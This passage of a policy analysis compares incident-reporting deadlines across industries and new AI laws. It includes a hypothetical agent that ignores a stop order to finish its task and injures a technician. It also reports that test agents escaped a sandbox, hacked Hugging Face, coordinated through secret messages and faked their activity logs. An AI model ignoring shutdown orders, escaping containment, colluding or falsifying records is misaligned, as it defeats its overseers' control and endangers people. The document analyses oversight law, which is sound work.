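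The NRC's last big revision, *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000), lengthened several deadlines to match when the agency needed the information. For instance, NRC staff want to look at a genuine emergency shutdown signal the same day, even if the reactor was already in a safe state. If a false signal sets off a safety system, the NRC usually wants the information only for its statistics on equipment reliability. The plant can then phone within 60 days instead of writing a full report, unless the false signal shut down a running reactor.

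In 2018 a petitioner asked the NRC to abolish all urgent notices for events that aren't emergencies. The agency's staff responded by proposing to drop six of the requirements. The NRC estimated that this would save the whole industry about $4 million in running costs before discounting, which is very little for an industry that runs dozens of reactors. The figure covers only some of the notices, but it suggests that short, early notices don't cost much once a company has people on duty to send them. All the requirements were still in the regulations in July 2026.

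Other regulators have lengthened their deadlines or proposed doing so. NHTSA's order used to require a first report of a serious crash within one day, but the 2025 version allows five days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches likely to put people at high risk.

### How often companies report on time

The best numbers come from medical devices. In a study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025, American researchers took about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers had sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

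| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown: dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, demonstrably missed the 30-day deadline. BMJ Group's headline figure is over 1.2 million, but more than half of those reports have missing or invalid dates, and some of them may have been on time. Two-thirds of the demonstrably late reports were more than six months old when they arrived, so a slightly longer deadline probably wouldn't have helped.

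The late reports included 1,004 deaths. About 7% of all death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Late reports were most common for the riskiest class of device. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

Most companies seem able to meet the deadline, because three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. Its spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that BD hadn't held back customer complaints. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because if a technician wrote down a reportable malfunction in 2018, then under the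 any-employee rule the company arguably knew about it in 2018. BD's explanation suggests that many late reports result from bad record-keeping, which a shorter deadline wouldn't fix.

In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. The company had built up thousands of reports of harm or malfunction before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive's account of an investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica.

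The study relies on the manufacturers' own dates and can't count reports that were never submitted. It also can't show why reports were late or whether anyone was hurt as a result. The researchers want the FDA to send warning letters, follow up with enforcement and perhaps publish the names of companies that are often late. They also recommend requiring every electronic submission to include the date the manufacturer learned of the event. This would cost little, and a regulator can't enforce a deadline without knowing the date it runs from.

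### Missing reports and useless ones

Unreported events are harder to study, but surveys give a rough idea of how common they are. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled questionnaires about medical devices from thousands of health workers. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, whose results varied enormously, so they don't give a precise rate of under-reporting. The gap is still large, and health workers in many places have no legal duty to report.

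Reporting can work much better than that. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the databases of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At least ten sources besides the main reporting system contributed to the count. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. Having several sources helps because a pilot may not notice a bird that a mechanic later finds in the engine.

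Regulators can also receive too many reports. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that his office was getting about 500 calls a week about data breaches. Roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to his staff that they didn't need to report. He also complained of incomplete reports. Companies presumably thought it safer to report too much than to risk a fine. Similarly, soon after the SEC's rule on cyberattacks took effect, some companies used the new section of the form, meant for material incidents, before they had decided whether theirs was material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different section, so that investors could tell the material attacks from the rest.

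In 2000, the NRC made its reporting rule more specific. The old rule required plants to report whenever "any engineered safety feature" switched on, but plants classified their equipment differently. Some left out emergency diesel generators, which matter a great deal in a blackout, while most included ventilation systems that matter much less. The revision replaced the phrase with a list of systems. The NRC expected fewer reports overall, even though some plants would have to report more. The revision still left some terms vague. Industry complained about words like "seriously degraded" and about needing more than 100 pages of guidance to understand the rule. The NRC replied that no rule could be precise enough to cover every situation, and kept the guidance with its worked examples.

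Vague terms also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear NHTSA rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language and said the faults were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles for those faults.

Exemptions can let companies avoid reporting. Many US states require companies to report data breaches but used to exempt encrypted data. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim summarise, found that some companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had stolen the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari also found that where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly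 because companies became more careful. This is some of the better evidence that a duty to report changes how companies behave, as well as what the government knows.

Requiring too many reports can also cause problems inside the company. One commenter told the NRC that plants might switch off safety systems during maintenance to avoid having to report a false alarm. The NRC thought the lighter rules for false alarms would remove most of the temptation, and kept collecting the data. Others warned that reports of false alarms would frighten the public. The agency answered that plants had been filing such reports since 1983 and that it had seen no undue public alarm.

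### A report on time that left out the worst part

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

At the time, NHTSA's order required a first report within one day and an update after ten. Cruise filed its first report on time, but both that report and the ten-day update described the collision and left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials about the crash, on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to show officials a video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection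 interfered. The law firm didn't find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, though it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. The state's Public Utilities Commission settled with the company for $112,500 in 2024, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

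The fines total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines alone would hardly have deterred it. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it couldn't run driverless taxis in its most important market without them.

Cruise's first report would count as a success under the BMJ study's method, which compares dates. A one-day deadline may make omissions easier to excuse, because a company can say it was still establishing the facts. That excuse was weak in Cruise's case, since so many employees already knew, and weaker still after ten days. Regulators can make omissions harder by asking specific questions, such as whether the vehicle moved again after the impact. A false "no" is harder to defend than an omission from a description. Regulators can also require a company to correct a report as soon as it learns that something important is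 missing.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Mandatory reporting schemes mostly collect reports of incidents that caused serious harm, which are a small share of all incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm.

Nuclear plants are an exception, since they must also report many near misses. The rule covers any condition that "could have prevented" certain safety systems from working. Industry asked the NRC to limit the rule to conditions that were preventing this when discovered, but the NRC refused. Plants must report a failed backup pump even if it wasn't needed that day, unless other equipment in the same system could have done the work. They don't have to report safety systems that switch on as part of a planned test, much as California exempts deception that a test was designed to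 elicit.

Aviation handles near misses differently, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for a similar reason. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

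Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then publish the reports in a database and warn of hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports in enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

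Pilots who report to NASA also get some protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation must not have been deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA also must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

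This deadline is unusual because nobody has to meet it. Pilots who miss it lose only the protection they would have gained by reporting in time. The ten-day limit also encourages pilots to write while they still remember what happened. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude and isn't sure whether anyone noticed would be wise to file a report that evening.

The ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since the 1970s. Many describe events that compulsory reporting would miss, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt. A crew might misread a badly drawn chart, or the crews of two flights with similar call signs might answer each other's instructions. People can also report what they were thinking, which flight data can't show. But like whistleblowers' tips, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. They may rise suddenly because flying has become more dangerous, or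 just because a union has reminded its members about the ten-day deadline.

American railroads tried to copy the idea, and NASA ran their system too. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that people can use for many different tasks. Wei and Heim, who work at the think tank RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They sorted the systems by seven features:

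- whether the aim is to learn or to hold someone accountable;
- who sends and who receives the reports;
- whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights;
- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what happens after a report arrives.

Wei and Heim chose their examples because the industries had well-established systems, and they didn't test one design against another, so their study is better at showing the options than at proving which works. It also leaves out whistleblowing and attacks on AI systems by outsiders.

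One of their main conclusions is that a single system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. People won't volunteer reports of their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation therefore separates the two, with compulsory accident reports to the authorities and voluntary, confidential reports to NASA. For AI, this might mean compulsory reports of serious incidents to a regulator and a separate channel for near misses, run by a body that can't punish anyone.

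Staged reporting, with an early notice followed by fuller reports, may be appropriate for grave incidents. AI systems are complex, so a developer may need weeks to work out why a model did something, but an early notice would let officials decide whether they need to act. The nuclear rules support this approach, provided the first notice has to include very little. Cruise's ten-day update suggests that later reports need checking too, because a company that left something out on the first day may leave it out again.

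Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and copying the FAA's close relationship with airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator. A promise not to suspend a pilot's licence is a strong incentive to report, but AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to worry about being fired, which such a promise wouldn't prevent.

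The lesson about collecting reports from several kinds of people seems easier to apply. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who'd had a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% had told the manufacturer and 10% had told a government agency. Someone harmed by an AI product will probably complain to the company that sold it, which may have built it on another company's model. If the developer's reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, the seller could hold the complaint for months before any deadline applies.

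## How soon must AI developers report, and when does the clock start?

California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The clock starts at different moments under these laws, so the shortest deadline won't necessarily bring the fastest reports.

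### The state deadlines

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority doesn't have to be Cal OES, which may learn of the incident two weeks after the police do.

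Reports under the 24-hour rule will often come too late to serve as early warnings. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds count only once harm has happened, so it probably wouldn't apply if thieves were about to use stolen model weights in an attack. New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, with the same weakness.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's 72-hour clock starts when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the reasonable-belief wording was in the act before the amendments. But when Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her memo on the agreed changes, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption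 Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination. With that trigger alone, a developer could have delayed the deadline by delaying its decision. The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 kept both triggers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the 72-hour deadline as a clear break with California's approach.

If New York's two triggers fall on different dates, a court would probably start the clock on the earlier one. Because the triggers are joined by "or", a developer might argue that it can choose between them and wait for its own determination. But under that reading, every developer could ignore the reasonable-belief clause.

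Illinois avoids the problem by starting the clock only when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The bill's text, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the Illinois House, described the deadline as 72 hours from when incidents occur, according to Cities 92.9, a local radio station. The bill's wording is more lenient, since under Didech's version a developer could miss the deadline before it knew that anything had gone wrong. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

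### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It doesn't give a number of days. The Code of Practice does, and its deadlines depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights;
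- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the incident is still unresolved after the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Companies that haven't signed the Code have only the Act's vaguer wording to follow. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

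A company has ten days to report a death and two days to report a power cut, probably because an outage can spread to hospitals and water pumps within hours, and officials can do something about it. But a model that has caused one death may cause another, so ten days seems long if the company hasn't fixed the fault.

Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it (or sometimes the business using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. The EU's medical device rules also use limits of 15, ten and two days. Until the provider has told the authorities, its investigation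 may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause. This gives an engineer who wants to change the model to see what went wrong a reason to send the notice early.

None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and running power grids, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts, that have their own EU safety laws.

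| Law | First report due | Clock starts | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Optional |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Not specified | Not specified |
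| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Every four weeks while unresolved, then a final report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Immediately once a causal link is likely; at most 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the serious incident, for the outer limit | Complete report if the first was incomplete |

### What does it mean to discover an incident?

SB 53 doesn't define "discover". An article for company lawyers on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, advises them to define it themselves. The advice is sensible, but it means each company decides, at least at first, when its own deadline begins.

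A strict company might start the clock at the first alert. That would be the safest choice, but the law seems unlikely to require it. Monitoring software produces many false alarms, so a developer that receives an alert has not necessarily discovered an incident.

Another company might start the clock when its engineers confirm the cause. This reading fits the definition better, because loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it *causes* death or injury. A developer that knows someone is hurt but not why arguably hasn't discovered an incident of that kind. But finding the cause of an AI model's behaviour can take weeks, and a company that would rather not report can prolong the search by assigning only one engineer to it.

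The third and weakest reading is that the clock starts when the lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. California's law, unlike New York's, doesn't mention a "determination". Its 24-hour emergency rule also depends on what the developer "discovers", and the word presumably means the same thing in both rules. If discovery required a legal opinion, a developer could know that people were about to die and not have to call anyone until its lawyers had finished.

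Most plausibly, a developer discovers an incident when it knows the facts that make the event reportable, even if no one has used the statutory term, but no court has ruled on this. In New York and Illinois, the clock can start earlier, once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that an incident has happened, even if the developer doesn't believe it. A developer can still avoid learning the facts, though. The three states' reporting sections also don't specify whose knowledge counts, so it's unclear whether the clock starts when an engineer learns the facts or when the legal department hears of them a week later. Under the FDA's rule for medical devices, by contrast, the deadline normally starts once any employee knows.

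### One incident, hour by hour

A hypothetical case shows how much it matters when the clock starts. It is set in June 2028, when all of these laws should be in force. A large frontier developer that has signed the Code sells an AI agent that helps run the pumps and valves of city heating networks.

At 09:00 on Monday 5 June, the developer's monitoring software indicates that an agent in one city kept working after an operator ordered it to stop. The engineer on duty suspects a network fault.

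**Monday, 11:00.** The heating company phones. The agent opened a valve, and hot water badly burned a technician.

**Monday, 15:00.** Engineers realise that the same agent is running in two other cities and has stopped responding to commands there too.

**Friday 9 June, 14:00.** Engineers confirm the cause. The agent received the order to stop and ignored it, because stopping would have left its task unfinished.

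**At 17:00 on Wednesday 14 June**, the developer's lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and therefore a critical safety incident.

The table gives the due date under each reading, leaving aside any extra time for weekends.

| Law | Counting from the alert | Counting from the confirmed cause | Counting from the lawyers' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | 20 June | 24 June | 29 June |
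| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 8 June, 09:00 | 12 June, 14:00 | 17 June, 17:00 |
| EU Code of Practice: 15 days for serious injury | 20 June | 24 June | 29 June |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: outer limit of 15 days | 20 June | 24 June | 29 June |

Article 55 gives no date to compute, although a company that met the Code's deadline could probably defend its timing.

In New York and Illinois, the phone call probably matters more than the alert. By 11:00 on Monday the developer knows that its agent ignored an order to stop and that someone is in hospital, which seems enough for a reasonable belief. A careful developer would report by 11:00 on Thursday 8 June. A less careful one might argue that it had only a suspicion until Friday, and report on the following Monday. In New York, it might even rely on the lawyers' determination and report on 17 June, 12 days after the alert, although people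 describe the law as having a three-day deadline.

On the more plausible readings of the law, the report California requires is due between 20 and 24 June. If the clock started only with the lawyers' finding, the report could arrive as late as 29 June, 24 days after the alert.

Under Article 73, the dates in the table are only the latest allowed. The provider has to report immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and that point came no later than Friday 9 June, arguably as early as Monday. The lawyers' finding doesn't matter, because the link is a question of fact.

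The 24-hour rule matters because of the situation in the other two cities. If the developer understands by 15:00 on Monday that more people could be badly burned, it must tell an appropriate authority by 15:00 on Tuesday. If it could wait for its lawyers, it would have until Thursday 15 June, ten days after it lost control of the valves.

If the technician had died, the state deadlines would stay the same, but the Code's would shorten to ten days, which is 15 June if counted from the alert. If the agent had wrecked the heating network without hurting anyone, the Code would require a report within two days, while the three states probably wouldn't require one.

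### What the report contains and who can read it

The first report to California can be very short. Cal OES's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois copied this list.

None of the three lists includes the date when the developer discovered the incident or formed a reasonable belief about it, although the deadline runs from that date. An official who receives a report on 29 June about an incident on 5 June can't tell from the required contents whether it is late. The researchers who studied late reports on medical devices asked the FDA to fix a very similar omission. Cal OES could presumably add a question about the date to its form without waiting for the legislature.

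The EU's Code of Practice requires much more. Among other things, companies must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, and what they have done or plan to do in response. They must also eventually provide a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The first report doesn't have to include all of this.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure online portal through which developers and members of the public submit reports to California. The portal wasn't ready when the law took effect. In late January 2026, the Mondaq article noted that Cal OES hadn't yet released it and was giving out contact details instead. Officials must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

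All three state laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. California allows Cal OES and the attorney general to share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives them from the start.

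These sharing rules don't mention other AI developers. If an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used software, other companies' agents may escape the same way, and warning those companies is the quickest way to prevent that. NASA's aviation reporting system gives pilots this kind of warning. Officials could perhaps issue a general warning without sharing the report, but the laws don't require them to.

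The public will get only yearly summaries, which start in California in January 2027, in New York in January 2028 and in Illinois by January 2029. All of them must be anonymized, which may be difficult because few companies train models above the computing threshold, and readers could guess the developer from almost any useful detail. Officials may respond by publishing little more than the number of incidents. But the New York and Illinois summaries must include any changes to the law that officials recommend.

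Little is known publicly about the reports filed so far. Cal OES's page on the law doesn't give a count, and its first summary isn't due until January. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois haven't started. A low number in California's summary would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident excludes so much and developers decide for themselves what meets it.

### The price of reporting late

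California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the same limits for Illinois. People harmed by an AI model can't sue the developer under the New York or Illinois acts for failing to report.

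These fines are small for the companies involved. A large frontier developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with €20 billion is €600 million.

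A company could rationally risk California's fine if reporting an incident would delay a profitable launch. Possible damage to its reputation, and the chance that an employee will reveal the incident anyway, may be stronger reasons to report. Cruise lost far more from its suspended permits than from its fines, but SB 53 doesn't create a permit that the state could suspend.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would set a federal deadline. The bill allows 72 hours for incident reports, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed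 doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same reasonable-belief trigger as Illinois. Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill differs from the state laws in several important ways:

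- Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody got hurt.
- The 24-hour emergency deadline would run from when the developer discovers the dangerous incident. In the states it runs from when the developer discovers the danger.
- The maximum fine of $1 million would apply separately to each day of a violation, and to frontier developers of any size.

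A report filed 100 days late could therefore cost a developer up to $100 million. The wider definition may matter even more, because reports under the 24-hour rule could then warn of a deadly attack with stolen weights before anyone got hurt.

In exchange, the bill would ban new state reporting duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban. Judged by the incident rules alone, this looks like a reasonable bargain, because the federal deadline would be at least as short as all three states' deadlines and its definition of an incident would be wider. But the states could not go further later, as California's governor now wants to, and a future Congress might weaken the only law left.

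The state laws already contain a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. Each allows officials to recognise a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, though California might not get one.

In September 2026, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan's rewrite was set to expand incident reporting as well as spare stricter state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without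 him. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department, which would decide which models the law covers. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill also covers some discoveries that aren't incidents in the usual sense, such as evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* gives the full list, which includes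 models that try to resist shutdown.

### Should developers report sooner?

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports Moran's bill because it would let leaders respond before incidents grow into bigger threats, the Gladewater Mirror reported. AI incidents can grow quickly. An agent can probe thousands of computers in an afternoon, and thieves can copy stolen weights as often as they like. A report that arrives after 15 days may be useful mainly as a record of what happened.

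Cal OES couldn't do much with an early report by itself, though. SB 53's reporting section requires it to review incident reports and allows it to pass them on, but doesn't give it the power to order a developer to stop. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days before completing a full finding. A 72-hour deadline would be much more useful alongside this power than it would be in California today, although Cal OES could still use the time to alert the police, the federal government or a hospital.

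California gives developers 15 days to report a date, a reason and a short statement, which most of them could write in an hour. American nuclear plants have eight hours or less to give a similar kind of notice. Companies can reasonably object to a 72-hour deadline for a full explanation, because they know very little after three days and a hasty report may name the wrong cause, but California doesn't require a full explanation even within 15 days.

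Under the state laws, a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. In the heating case, it could write on 8 June that an agent had injured a technician and that the cause was under investigation, and never write again. Officials wouldn't learn that the agent had ignored the order to stop, which is the fact that other cities using the agent most need to know. Moran's bill would require supplements as information becomes available, and the Code of Practice also sets deadlines for them. California could get most of the benefit of both approaches by requiring a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report a month or two later.

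Lawyers will still worry about putting early guesses in writing. The exemption from public-records requests doesn't necessarily stop an injured person's lawyer from obtaining the notice in a lawsuit, so a nervous company may write as little as it can. Under the FDA's rules for device makers, a report isn't an admission that the device caused the harm, which reduces this problem. New York's law partly addresses it, since a large developer that has reported an incident can still argue in court that someone else was responsible.

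## Did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Cal OES told legislators that the event didn't meet SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. That answer was defensible when Cal OES gave it, but evidence that came out about two weeks later makes it doubtful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

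OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and put them in a sandbox with no route to the open internet, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. No human told the agents to attack another company, but they exploited a software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers.

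Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its test. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. They ran on several models, mainly an unreleased one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The attack injured nobody, and the investigators said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests.

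### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require harm that didn't happen here. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each of these conditions was met, and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the attack.

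They were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive because so little was public. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But the agents may just have used every means they could find, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

According to Mission Local, METR, one of the outside groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

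The faked logs are the stronger evidence, because a developer relies on logs to see what its agents are doing. The law covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so the agents' purpose matters. OpenAI could argue that they weren't trying to fool its monitors. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Still, it is hard to see why an agent would falsify a record of its own actions except to mislead whoever reads it, probably OpenAI's staff.

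OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, on set tasks in a closed environment, and not deception, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of test. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company, and it presumably didn't plan for forged logs either. One could argue that switching off the safety filters invited every kind of bad behaviour, but on that reading a developer could exempt almost anything by calling it a test.

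The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that better autonomous hacking makes more serious harm possible, but they say most improvements in AI do too. They also think that an attack with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of one that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

They are right about the scale, but these agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed.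 Having published this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack showed no material increase in risk. METR's findings weaken that argument further, because hundreds of agents that coordinate and falsify their records are harder to catch than a single agent that does neither.

Given METR's findings, OpenAI probably had to report the attack. But the 15 days might not have started in July. If the deception made the attack reportable, they would start when OpenAI discovered the deception, which may have been weeks later. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one since then without the public knowing.

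### What Cal OES told the legislature

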